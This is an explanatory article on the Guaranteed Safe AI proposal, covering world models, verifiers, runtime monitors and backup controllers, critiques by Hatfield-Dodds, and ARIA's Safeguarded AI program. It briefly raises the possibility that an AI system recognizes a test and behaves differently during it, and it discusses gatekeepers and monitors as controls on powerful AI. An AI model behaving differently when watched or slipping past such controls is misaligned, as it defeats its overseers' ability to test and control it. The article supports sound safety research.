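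Similar accidents in two kinds of agent are weak evidence that a problem has carried over from one to the other. The evidence is stronger if the accidents have the same cause and removing it prevents the failure in both agents. A language model on the grid can choose only from the listed moves, which limits what it can do wrong. A good result there is therefore little evidence of how the same model would behave with access to a computer.

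### A plan to verify AI against models of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to do for powerful AI systems roughly what model checkers do for agents on a grid. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest PCTL as one of the specification languages. The verifier could provide a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a limit with more computation.

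The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator learned from data is near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proven consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. A model of a MiniGrid room is comparatively easy to check.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence, because it assumes that the system will face similar inputs after deployment. A system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models but not demanding guarantees, because 0.4% is an observed failure rate.

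### Can a world model be good enough?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that using a world model just replaces the problem of showing that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather put the effort into listing possible threats and examining them directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also suggest including uncertainty in the model. In a footnote, they calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps is actually safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound falls to about one half after 693 steps. The answer is sound, but a guarantee over many steps means little unless the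 model is very accurate.

They also argue that an AI would need accurate predictions to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it seems because an attacker only needs to predict the outcome of one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. The AI's predictions could also be accurate but in a form that people can't check.

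#### Using a cautious model

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, argues that an inexact model can still support a guarantee, provided it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen, and possibly more. On a grid, such a model might let a ball roll in any direction at any time. An agent that is safe in this model is safe however the ball really moves. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people the same way, as a set of possible behaviors instead of one prediction.

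This makes the system less useful, as with shields that assume a hostile opponent. The dispute over DNA shows how much usefulness could be lost. Hatfield-Dodds considers it far beyond current science to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans. The reply suggests a simpler test that rejects a sequence if any protein the virus produces could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. It covers only one route to harm, and the reply acknowledges that the wider defense system it would belong to is too hard to build today.

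A cautious model can still be wrong. If the modeler assumes a slip probability between 0.05 and 0.15 and spilled oil raises it above that range, the guarantee no longer holds. A *runtime monitor* can help by comparing observations with the model's predictions and switching to a backup controller when they differ. This works only if the first unexpected event is harmless, such as a slip far from lava, rather than the accident itself.

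#### Shorter guarantees

Critics also expect guarantees to cover only short periods. The reply argues that short guarantees could still be useful, because a system could shut down or switch to a safe mode unless a new check succeeds. It describes a design in which a trusted backup controller takes over if the main controller is about to move the system out of the region from which the backup can recover. A shield on a grid works similarly.

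Shorter periods make each check easier, but risk still adds up between checks. With ε = 0.001, model error contributes up to 0.020 over 20 steps. Five such periods in a row contain 100 steps, so their combined limit is again 0.095. Frequent checks reduce the total only if they lead to a better model or stop the system before an accident.

#### Networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify verification, but the conclusions might not apply to the program that actually runs.

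This is a strong objection to proofs about everything a large network might do. It doesn't rule out checking each output before anyone acts on it, which the proposal also allows. The small module in Corsi and colleagues' robot also avoids the problem, as long as the safety rules can be expressed using only distances.

#### Where the two sides agree

Hatfield-Dodds and the reply partly agree. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one part of AI safety work. The reply doesn't claim to solve all of AI safety, and calls the approach unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. It recommends the approach for non-chaotic systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains.

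Researchers still disagree about how much danger such applications could remove. According to the reply, verified software and infrastructure should make large-scale attacks harder. A critic quoted in the reply doubts that methods that can't guarantee a drone's safety will protect against losing control of advanced AI. Both could be right, since protecting a power grid is useful even if other risks remain.

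### A research program changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put part of the idea into practice with a £59 million program. The program's original plan, from early 2024, was to use AI in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

Program director David Dalrymple stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for this work because he expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the necessary abilities soon, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA later also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. In the revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), Nora Ammann moves £18 million from training AI models to verification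 tools and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

ARIA attributes these changes to faster AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and the open availability of risky AI systems. The changes don't concede that the critics were right about world models, and existing projects on physical applications continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, whereas one function call generates the model of a grid world.

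An accurate model is nevertheless easier to obtain in cybersecurity, since a program, like a grid world, has written rules. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The guarantee would still cover only the software. A critic quoted in the reply points out that engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software would run correctly, but had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not stop the program.
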